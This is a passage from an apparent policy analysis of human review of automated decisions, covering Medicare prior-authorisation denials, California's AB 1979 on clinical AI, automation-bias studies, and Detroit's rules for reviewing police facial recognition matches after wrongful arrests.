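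None of these figures shows how long a clinician spent on a denial, what the software had recommended, or how often the two disagreed. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for data on appeals, overturned decisions and response times, and complained that it had not released comprehensive data, according to *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Payer Issues).

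Proper review of the 20,000 refusals would not have been expensive. At five minutes each, it would have taken about 1,700 hours, or three months' work for three or four full-time clinicians. CMS could ask the two companies how many hours their clinicians spent on WISeR and compare the totals with this estimate.

In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal of the pilot. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and opponents may try to end the pilot in the next spending bill.

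### Why denials are easier to regulate

A medical denial is a single decision with a date and a letter. The reviewer needs a professional licence, and the insurer already holds the claim, the policy and whatever medical records the doctor sent. Unlike triage nurses, few reviewers have to decide within minutes. A legislature can therefore answer most of the eight questions in terms insurers use every day.

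Errors are also easier to find here than in bail courts or radiology. An outside doctor can review the same file and decide whether the insurer should have paid, as happened with van Terheyden, and a wrongly denied patient gets a denial letter. Since a wrong approval costs the insurer money, legislators can leave most approvals to software and save doctors' time for refusals. This is less safe for risky treatments, because an unnecessary operation can also harm the patient.

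The most obvious omission from the three state laws is a limit on how many denials a medical director can sign in a day. The laws also do not address the pressure on reviewers. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared, and the new laws would not stop an insurer from tying bonuses to such a scorecard.

None of the three expressly requires an insurer to record the software's recommendation alongside the reviewer's decision and reasons. Colorado's audit logs come closest, but the AI system generates them, and they may contain nothing about the reviewer's part.

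Outside California, human review requirements also fail to cover delays. If software in Georgia or Colorado keeps asking a surgeon for more paperwork, the insurer has not issued a denial, so human review is not required. WISeR's early months suggest that this matters, since patients were in pain while they waited, whether or not their requests were eventually approved.

Public data do not fill these gaps. Since March 2026, insurers in several government-regulated markets have had to publish their approval and denial rates for prior authorisation each year, but these rates do not show whether doctors read the files. Insurers also report one set of figures for all medical services together, excluding prescription drugs, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Becker's Payer Issues'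 *Where prior authorization stands* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests in 2025 and insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces denied 18%.

### The case against counting seconds

Insurers can reasonably argue that review time is a poor measure when claims are simple. If a clinic bills twice for the same test on the same day, a doctor learns no more by looking at the second bill for five minutes than for five seconds. In an interview carried by the broadcaster OPB, a reporter summarised Cigna's position that automation gets providers paid quickly and leaves medical directors more time for complex cases. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors.

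A minimum review time would also be easy to game. A doctor could open a file, do something else and sign the denial later, and the log would still show enough time. Even a slow review can be bad, as when the second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and still reached an absurd conclusion.

The argument is much weaker for the claims that Cigna rejected on medical grounds. Rejecting a duplicate bill takes no medical judgment, so it doesn't require a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) automatically block wrongly coded claims but, as ProPublica points out, don't use that system to reject care on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden, in a letter signed by a doctor, that his test was not "medically necessary". If 1.2 seconds was enough to see the mismatch, the doctor contributed only a signature, which made the software's decision look like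 a medical one.

Review times can still help detect the worst cases. An average of 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record, whatever the claim. But an average of four minutes is weak evidence of a careful review, so a regulator would do better to treat very short reviews as a reason to examine the decisions themselves.

That check can take little time. Suppose a regulator draws 200 denials at random from a batch of 300,000 and has independent doctors spend five minutes on each. The review would take about 17 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for the whole batch. If the doctors would have approved 20 of the 200 claims, the error rate is about 10%, give or take four percentage points, which implies roughly 17,000 to 43,000 wrong denials in the batch. The regulator could then require full review for the procedures with the most errors and let the insurer handle the rest as quickly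 as it likes.

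## California's law on clinical judgment and AI

California regulates the use of AI in treating patients through Assembly Bill (AB) 1979, which is separate from SB 1120, its law on insurance reviews. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mia Bonta, who chairs the Assembly's health committee, wrote the bill, and the California Nurses Association (CNA), a union, sponsored it. Bonta's March draft would have banned AI from any activity that requires a clinician's professional judgment. The enacted version only requires hospitals and clinics to leave clinicians able to use that judgment, and an inspector would struggle to prove a violation.

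### What the act requires

The main duty falls on health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices. Whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, they must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" (enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). The act doesn't give examples of reasonable steps. Training, adequate staffing and a working "reject" button might all count, but a hospital can't tell from the text whether it needs all three.

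The act also bans organisations from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Nor may they use AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in such a function, for example by having a receptionist follow software prompts to assess a patient's chest pain. Trainees working towards a licence may use these tools under supervision.

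The ban on independent AI adds less than it seems to. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) points out that the state already allowed only licensed humans to practise medicine, and that AI may not diagnose or treat patients. The act adds an explicit ban that applies to the organisation deploying the tool and covers the work of nurses and other licensed professionals.

The act defines a clinical decision support system as an AI system whose predictions, recommendations or similar outputs aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The emergency department software that recommends urgency levels would clearly qualify. Software for booking, reminders, payment and patient education doesn't qualify, as long as the task requires no licence. The act also exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment.

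That last exemption may be hard to apply, because something a hospital would call communication may also change the medical advice a patient receives. Many hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician checks and sends. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes a study of such drafts for cancer patients. The study suggested that doctors may adopt the software's clinical assessment when they meant only to save typing.

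### How the drafts changed

The bill began in February as a placeholder with no AI provisions. The table shows the bill's rule on professional judgment across the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026).

| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| 16 March | No AI for "any activity requiring" professional judgment |
| 9 April | No AI "to replace" professional judgment |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on AI output; a licensed professional must exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving one |
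| 17 June | No clinical decision based solely on AI output; the professional need only retain the ability to exercise judgment |
| 2 July, kept in the act | Organisations must take reasonable steps to preserve that ability |

The April changes responded to complaints from doctors, hospitals and technology companies. A coalition of opponents argued that nobody could tell when AI "replaces" judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026). The committee proposed the "based solely" wording instead. That wording had the same weakness as Article 22 of the GDPR, since a doctor could avoid it by glancing at one other piece of information. But it set a test for individual decisions. If a doctor approved a prescription without opening the chart or seeing the patient, an inspector could have used the computer logs to argue that she had relied solely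 on the AI.

In June, the bill's wording changed from "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise", which is probably the most important change in its history. The April wording required a doctor to think about the recommendation, while the June wording required her employer to leave her free to do so. Lawyers can easily miss the difference. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), written for its clients, describes the act as requiring that a provider "exercises" independent judgment.

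The July version dropped the "based solely" rule and added "reasonable steps", so a hospital can now defend itself by showing that it tried to protect its doctors' independence, even if they lose it. Legislators also deleted a definition of "clinical decision" that expressly included assessing a patient's condition and educating patients about their health problems. The enacted text lists patient education among its exclusions.

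The definition of decision support became narrower too. The July version covered any "automated decision system", including statistical models. The enacted version covers only AI, which California law defines as a system that can infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. A score that adds fixed points for age and blood pressure may therefore fall outside the main duty, even if doctors follow it more closely than they would a chatbot.

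The enacted law also dropped the penalties for hospitals. As late as 2 July, the text in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) subjected licensed facilities and clinics to enforcement under the state's health facility laws. Earlier versions had also made every violation "unfair competition", which is grounds for a civil lawsuit. The enacted section is instead in the Business and Professions Code and places physicians under the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart. Other licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence. The section specifies no penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps.

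The act preserves the existing powers of enforcement agencies, so a hospital that ignores the duty could still face legal action. California's unfair competition law already covers any "unlawful" business practice, and a lawyer might argue that breaking AB 1979 is one. Enforcement through that argument is less certain than through a penalty written into the act.

### The dispute over the ban

CNA wanted a ban because it expected employers to reduce clinicians to signing off on a machine's work. The Assembly health committee's analysis summarises CNA's case against "the false promise of a human-in-the-loop model", in which AI makes the substantive decision and the clinician supervises. CNA preferred "human in command", under which AI could not replace a licensed clinician in any task the law requires one to do. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, added that patients often don't know when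 AI is involved in their care.

The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, replied that the ban would effectively prohibit AI in patient assessment, even under a doctor's direct supervision. The California Hospital Association said that hospitals couldn't remove AI from their electronic records without disrupting care. Farouk's May letter to legislators, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), gave early cancer detection and warnings that a patient is deteriorating as examples of what good tools can do. TechNet, a technology lobby, wanted the bill to distinguish between high-risk and low-risk uses.

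These were strong objections to the March draft. For example, hospital software might warn nurses about possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Assessing the patient requires professional judgment, so the ban would probably have covered the warning even if a nurse then examined the patient herself. The ban would have prevented nominal review, but it would also have blocked useful advice.

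By June the bill was weaker and barred only decisions based on AI alone. The California Hospital Association had written in its letter on the early draft that doctors "retain full decision-making authority at all times", and a hospital where that was true should have been able to accept the June version. The amendments nevertheless continued, and they won over some opponents. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as "Neutral as Amended", and the state's medical association is absent from the Medical Board's August list of opponents. Kaiser Permanente, TechNet and the health records company Epic were still on that list.

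The law therefore permits the arrangement CNA had warned about. AI can work out the diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor can sign off, provided she was able to disagree. The union still celebrated the passage of the bill and of a companion bill on overriding AI, which Newsom later vetoed. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* called the pair "the nation's strongest protections" against untested AI.

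### A doctor who approves in batches

Suppose a California clinic uses AI to recommend medication changes for patients with high blood pressure. Each evening, a physician opens a list of 80 recommendations, ticks "select all" and approves them. She finishes in two minutes, or 1.5 seconds per patient, close to the pace at Cigna.

| Question | Draft of 23 April | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | Automated or generative systems that inform patient care | AI that aids decisions on diagnosis, treatment or timing |
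| Moment | When the professional reviews and approves the decision | Whenever AI output informs care |
| Who | A licensed professional | A licensed provider acting within their scope of practice |
| What the person sees | Not specified | Not specified |
| Power | Independent judgment, which the person must exercise | The ability to exercise independent judgment |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified |
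| Record | None | None |
| Breach | Penalties for facilities and clinics, unfair competition claims, action by licensing boards | Medical boards for physicians, injunctions for unlicensed practice |

Under the April draft, an inspector would have had a good case against the clinic. The physician looked only at the AI's output, so the decisions rested solely on it, and the clinic had failed to ensure that she exercised any judgment. The clinic might have answered that she already knew the patients, but the inspector could have checked how many she had ever seen.

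Under the enacted text, the clinic can reply that she was free to open any chart and reject any recommendation. The inspector would have to show that something took this freedom away, and the best evidence would be her working conditions. If the clinic gives her two minutes for the list because another 80 patients are waiting, in practice she can't disagree. The clinic has probably complied if it gives her two hours and she chooses to go home early.

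This has one advantage over the April wording, which is that it focuses on the employer, who controls the schedule, the software and the reaction to dissent. A rule about whether the doctor used her judgment can easily be used to punish doctors. The act would be much stronger if it specified what employers must provide, such as a maximum number of approvals per hour.

The inspector could also invoke the ban on AI performing licensed work. If the physician does nothing but click, the software is arguably prescribing by itself. The Amsterdam court's treatment of Uber's reviewers suggests that a judge might accept this kind of argument. But "independently" could also mean only that no licensed person approved the result, and the question will stay open until a California court decides it.

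The Medical Board already has simpler grounds for acting against the physician. California requires an appropriate examination before a doctor prescribes, and doctors must meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that reasonably careful colleagues would use in the same circumstances. A doctor who changes 80 prescriptions without looking at a chart would have trouble defending herself under either rule. She faces a clearer risk than the clinic that designed the list and added the "select all" button. The board took a neutral position on AB 1979 and expects minor enforcement costs unless it seeks an injunction, so it doesn't seem to be preparing for many new cases.

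### Bills that protect the override

The companion bill, AB 2575, dealt with two of the gaps in the table. It would have required employers to give each clinician a written notice explaining how the system works, its limits and its data, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. Under the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), the notice would also have had to tell workers they could override an output when their judgment, the standard of care or the law called for it. The bill would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker for overriding the system or for relying on it.

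AB 2575 also addressed the blame that falls on clinicians when software fails. California law already stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The bill would have also stopped a company that developed or deployed the system from escaping liability by arguing that the doctor should have overridden it. This would have given vendors and hospitals a financial reason to care whether the override works in practice.

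Newsom objected that the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence was impractical, and that the labour commissioner, who would have handled retaliation complaints, has no medical expertise. The second objection is fair, because if a hospital fires a nurse for ignoring a sepsis warning, someone has to decide whether ignoring it was reasonable. But the legislature could solve this by having a licensing board decide the medical question and leaving the employment question to the commissioner. Holland & Knight report that the governor praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

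The governor signed two related bills on the same deadline. SB 503 requires developers to document a system's training data, performance and foreseeable risks for the organisations that use it. Those organisations must monitor the system for biased effects, but the clinicians who use it may never see the documents. From July 2027, SB 947 will require a hospital to have independent evidence before it fires a nurse on an algorithm's recommendation. AB 1979 contains no similar requirement for treating a patient on an algorithm's recommendation.

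In Congress, Senator Ed Markey's Right to Override Act combines the right to depart from an AI recommendation with a procedure for doing so, training, and protection from retaliation. These provisions would help a nurse who disagrees with the software but fears her manager. They would do little about the physician with 80 approvals, who hasn't looked at what she is approving and so has no disagreement to protect. The act was still a bill according to Khan's August 2026 survey, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

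Pennsylvania's House Bill (HB) 1925, as introduced in 2025, comes closer to her case. It covers insurers, hospitals and clinicians, and would require a human to make the final decision after an individualised assessment of the patient. Approving a list all at once is hard to describe as 80 individual assessments. Organisations would also have to disclose their use of AI and attest to state agencies that they have minimised bias. If the bill hasn't passed when the legislative session ends on 30 November 2026, it will have to be reintroduced.

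### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

A right to override AI helps only if clinicians notice when they should use it. In support of her bill, Bonta cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians used X-rays to help diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Assembly health committee reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and 76–78% of the time with a well-designed AI model. Accuracy fell to 62% with a systematically biased model, and explaining how the AI had reached its output did not solve the problem.

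The good model raised clinicians' accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11. If hospitals were split between the two models, AI would lower average accuracy once more than about a quarter of clinicians used the biased one. Faulty tools do reach patients. The committee describes a sepsis prediction tool that hundreds of US hospitals adopted in 2017 after it performed well in internal tests. A 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

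*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

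The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it didn't measure how well the radiologists would have done unaided. A system that is wrong in 30% of cases would also be a very bad product. But a better product might make errors harder to notice, much as a long run of normal X-rays makes an abnormal one harder to notice.

Language models seem to cause similar errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors were given six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. Half got correct advice on every case, and the rest got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85% in the group with correct advice and 73% in the other.

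All of these doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Their results weaken the case for bills that rely on training, although the trial had no untrained group and can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without it. The trial was also small, and the doctors didn't meet the patients, whose appearance might have made them doubt the advice.

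### AI alone and doctors with AI

Doctors can also do worse by rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Perhaps it barely helped the doctors because many of them treated it as a search engine or discounted answers that conflicted with their own.

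A second trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), had a better result. In it, 92 doctors answered questions about how they would manage patients, which may have several reasonable answers. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so the gap between AI and unaided doctors on written cases has probably grown.

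If AI is more accurate than the doctor reviewing it, mandatory review can introduce errors. As with overrides in court, review improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects more errors than she introduces, and an AI that gets 92 of 100 diagnoses right leaves her only eight to correct. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found a broader version of this pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better, while adding AI tended to increase it where people were better.

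This is a serious argument against requiring a doctor to reconsider every output, and it partly supports AB 1979's mild wording, which doesn't require this. It is a much weaker argument for removing the doctor, because in written cases somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them up. A hospital AI may get an incomplete record or a patient who is too confused to describe the pain.

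People can also catch mistakes that look correct in the data. The Assembly health committee describes a model that was trained on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients and recommended sending patients with asthma home. Those patients had died less often, but only because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its prediction, but a doctor who knew about the intensive treatment could see that sending these patients home would be dangerous.

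Hospitals can use AI to direct human attention to the cases that need it most. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 105,000 women, AI sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, while two radiologists read every scan in the comparison group. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, without significantly increasing false alarms. A radiologist still saw every mammogram, so a California hospital could adopt the same method under AB 1979.

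A hospital could also use Dratsch and colleagues' method to measure whether its reviewers notice errors. The blood pressure clinic could add five deliberately wrong recommendations to the physician's list each week, with software blocking them from reaching patients. If she approved 45 of the 50 she saw over ten weeks, the clinic would know that her review was failing, however much time the log recorded. California could name such a test as one of the "reasonable steps" and let inspectors ask for the results.

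## Detroit's review steps for police facial recognition

Detroit's police department has written rules on who examines a facial recognition match, who confirms it, and what other evidence officers need before they arrest anyone. The city accepted these rules in June 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had arrested for a theft he didn't commit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, describes the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false match. An analyst, two supervisors, a detective, a line-up witness, a prosecutor and a magistrate all had a chance to prevent his arrest.

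### From a blurry still to a ranked list

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Cameras recorded him from above in poor light. Five months later a detective asked for a facial recognition search, and the department's Crime Intelligence Unit passed the request to the Michigan State Police. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search from police records and testimony.

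Facial recognition software turns the face in a photo into a mathematical template and compares it with the template of every face in a database. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring photos in order. The score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. The right person may be anywhere on the list, or missing from it. Some agencies set a minimum score, but Michigan's system appears to return a fixed number of candidates however low they score.

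The state police searched about 49 million licence, identity card and arrest photos with two matching programs. Each program returned 243 candidates, or roughly one per 200,000 photos. Long lists are not unusual. New York's police system returned 200 or more candidates, according to an affidavit published by the defence lawyers' association NACDL (2019). The people on these lists look like the suspect, but if the suspect's photo isn't in the database, they are all the wrong person.

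Williams's expired driving licence photo came ninth on one of the two lists. Neither program returned his current licence photo, although it was also in the database. A separate search of an FBI system found no candidates.

### Where each review failed

The state police analyst picked Williams out of the 486 results by eye. The analyst recorded that the still's quality was "poor" and that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, chin and four other features were obstructed or not visible. That was a good reason to abandon the search, but the analyst sent the match to a supervisor, who approved it four minutes later. According to King, the supervisor received the still and Williams's photo, so the supervisor could check only whether the two faces looked alike. Detroit's own unit then forwarded the lead to a detective without comparing the photos.

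The lead report stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, never checked where Williams had been during the theft. Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit. A salesperson had spoken to the thief in person for about 25 seconds, but the store's staff did not take part in a line-up. Bussa instead showed six photos to a security contractor who had only watched the same video. She already knew about the match and held a still from the video next to the photos while she chose.

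Bussa's usual supervisors were out, so a timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience approved the warrant request. The request called the search result a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. The prosecutor and the magistrate never received the video. Both could have refused the warrant, but they lacked the facts that would have given them reason to. These are allegations, and the city settled without admitting liability.

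Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. According to the complaint, the officers who questioned him realised the mistake when he held the still up to his face. Almost four months before the arrest, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019) policy had limited searches to violent crime and home invasion. The search in his case predated that limit, and nobody used the new policy to reconsider the outstanding warrant.

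### How a line-up repeats the error

A photo line-up can repeat a facial recognition error even when the witness saw the crime. Detroit police, for example, arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), the software had selected her because she resembled the person in the video, while police had chosen the other five photos by hand. A witness with a fairly accurate memory of the carjacker would naturally pick the closest lookalike.

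As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all leads are right and a witness picks a guilty suspect's photo 60% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance that the suspect is guilty from 50% to 86%. But if the software chose the innocent suspect because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt only to 60%. The police would probably treat both identifications as equally strong evidence.

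ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that a "rigged lineup" of this kind led to each wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit. Police stopped Michael Oliver, another victim, on his way to work on 31 July 2019, a day after the Williams line-up, and jailed him for more than two days over a stolen phone, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. He later sued the same detective.

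### The steps in the 2024 settlement

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the rest of the agreement, including the police directives and the forms that officers must fill in. A search now goes through these steps:

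1. A detective trained in facial recognition sends a still photo to the Crime Intelligence Unit. The case must involve robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, and the detective must have reasonable suspicion that the search will help. A shoplifting case like the one at Shinola no longer qualifies.
2. An examiner in the unit records the quality of the photo and must reject it if it is unsuitable. The examiner searches a database that includes police mugshots, and needs a supervisor's approval to ask the state police for a wider search.
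3. If the examiner finds a lead, at least one other examiner and a supervisor must confirm it. All three sign.
4. The unit writes a lead report with the original photo, any edits, and anything that makes the result less reliable. It must say how many other photos of the same person were in the database and when they were taken. The detective must attach the report to any warrant request.
5. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence, independent of the facial recognition lead, indicates that the suspect committed the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person. An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect presents the photos one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
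6. Before an arrest or warrant request, the detective needs further independent and reliable evidence, because a lead plus a line-up is not enough. The detective's commanding officer and the head of investigative operations must both approve in writing.

The line-up rule deals with a loophole that a simpler ban would have left. The directive prohibits line-ups from containing an image "derived from facial recognition", but Bussa could have argued that his photo of Williams didn't come from the search, because he had used the current licence photo and the software had matched the expired one. Under the new rule, Bussa would have needed separate evidence against Williams before showing anyone a line-up.

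Detectives must also learn how the technology works, what makes a photo unreliable, and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin. The department had 180 days to audit the arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023. If it found any that lacked independent evidence, it had to notify the prosecutor. The department also reports weekly and annually to the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body that must approve changes to the policy. Until June 2028 the court can enforce the agreement, and the department may not propose weakening its new protections.

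Some of the steps are older than the settlement. Detroit bought its software in 2017 for $1 million and used it for nearly two years without a policy, BridgeDetroit reports. The 2019 rules then required analysts to verify matches and get a supervisor's approval, and the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Policy* (2023) specified two examiners and a supervisor. After Woodruff sued, police chief James White added a requirement that two captains review warrant requests.

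### What an inspector could check

| Question | Detroit's rules | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and decisions | Searches of still photos for listed crimes, and the line-ups and arrests that follow | Whether they cover a lead that another force sends unasked |
| Moment | Before a lead reaches the detective, before a line-up, and before an arrest or warrant request | Very little |
| Who | Two examiners and a supervisor for the match, a supervisor for the line-up, two senior officers for the arrest | How accurate the examiners must be |
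| What the person sees | The photo, its flaws, and the dates of other photos of the candidate | The candidate's rank and similarity score |
| Power | To reject a search, a lead, a line-up or an arrest | Protection for an examiner who disagrees |
| Time | Not specified | A minimum per comparison, or a maximum caseload |
| Record | Signed reports, a list of other evidence, line-up recordings and search logs | Disagreements between examiners |
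| Breach | Dismissal, and court enforcement until June 2028 | What happens to the criminal charges |

An inspector could check much of this by reading fifty case files. Each file should contain a qualifying crime, three signatures on the lead, evidence from before the line-up, and two approvals of the arrest. If a file has only a lead and a line-up identification, the department has broken the rule, even if everyone involved believed the suspect was guilty. This test is clearer than any an inspector could take from the other protocols described so far.

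The quality of the independent evidence is harder to judge. The form has boxes for phone data, DNA and eyewitness testimony, which are among the directive's examples, and three more marked "Other". A detective might tick a box because phone records put the suspect somewhere in Detroit that day, which would also be true of several hundred thousand other people. The form should require a sentence explaining how the evidence connects the suspect to the crime.

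The department could also discard its search log too soon. It must keep the log for at least one year, but Williams sued more than two years after the search that led to his arrest. The lead report should remain in the case file if police seek a warrant, but an inspector would need the log to count unsuccessful searches or find one that a detective never disclosed.

### How accurately people match faces

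People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, even when it is their job. The ACLU cites *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White et al., 2015) in the Woodruff case. In that study, participants reviewed candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications and made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better.

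Natural ability also helps. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) measured how likely a person was to rate two photos of the same face as more similar than two photos of different faces. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score would be 1. The median was 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.83 for "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces, and 0.68 for students. Detroit could therefore gain a lot by testing its examiners. The settlement's training provisions are mainly for detectives and their supervisors, and they include no accuracy test for the people who compare the photos.

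Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging the ratings of several examiners who had judged the photos separately gave better results than one examiner working alone. Detroit's directive says that the first examiner must "corroborate this lead with" a second, which permits the first to ask a colleague whether she agrees instead of having her judge the photos separately.

Suppose each examiner wrongly accepts 10% of lookalikes. If their errors are independent, both accept the wrong person in only 1% of cases. If the second examiner instead defers to the first in half of cases, both accept the wrong person in 5.5%. Even examiners who work separately probably won't achieve 1%, since the same shadow or cap can mislead both of them. Requiring agreement also means police will lose some good leads. If each examiner recognises 80% of true matches, two independent examiners will both recognise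 only 64%.

The Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework*, a preliminary set of model rules for US policing, is stricter about independence. As one option for facial recognition, it suggests a third-party forensic examiner who checks whether they "independently would reach the same result" as the software. The EU AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately. Detroit could do something similar with little extra work by giving the second examiner the still and ten candidates without revealing the first examiner's choice. It could sometimes leave out the chosen person to see whether the second examiner picks someone anyway.

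The Policing Project would let a state authority decide which form of review suits each tool. It would also allow AI to operate without human review where review is impractical or would make results worse, but only if tests show that the system meets an "exceptionally high performance threshold". A search with a blurry still is a bad candidate for this exception, because even software that performs very well on passport photos can return 243 wrong people if the culprit is not in the database.

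### Whether police follow the rules

Woodruff's arrest is the best evidence that a written rule may not be enough. White said the line-up had already violated department policy, because including the photo the software had matched was like putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup", according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The lead detective also knew that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant, but did not go back to ask them. Requiring more people to sign off on the original match would not have prevented either mistake.

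Outsiders can rarely tell whether other police forces corroborate their facial recognition leads, because police often don't disclose the searches. An October 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, quoted by the ACLU, obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police in 15 states and found that authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" that they had used the software. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't ask whether police had independent evidence. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Detroit's settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell the defence when they used facial recognition as evidence.

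The audit of older cases, due by the end of 2024, could have shown how often Detroit's detectives relied on a facial recognition lead and a line-up alone. But the department's own civil rights division was to conduct it, and the agreement doesn't require publication or direct notice to the people arrested. Someone who pleaded guilty after a false match would depend on the prosecutor to act. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged after a scan and a line-up "often face significant pressure to plead guilty".

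The regular reports reveal little about compliance either. The weekly report must give the number of searches and leads and any confirmed policy violations. The annual report adds lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped. Neither has to include how many leads the second examiner rejected or how many turned out to be the wrong person. If the second examiner confirmed every lead for a year, the Board could not tell from the required figures.

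Dismissal is also a severe penalty to apply to every violation, from a missing form to an arrest without evidence. A supervisor who finds a small breach may prefer not to treat it as a violation. Smaller penalties for minor breaches might make supervisors more willing to report them. Dismissal could be reserved for officers who hide a search or invent the independent evidence.

### The case for the tool and for a ban

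Detroit's mayor, police chief and county prosecutor all resisted calls for a ban after the Williams and Oliver cases became public, according to BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD's facial recognition policy*. Police have a reasonable argument for keeping the tool. If nobody recognises a murderer recorded on camera, a search may give detectives the only name they have. A wrong name does limited harm if detectives quietly check it and move on. Bussa could have cleared Williams by finding out where he was that evening. Eyewitnesses also misidentify people when no software is involved, so a ban wouldn't end wrongful arrests.

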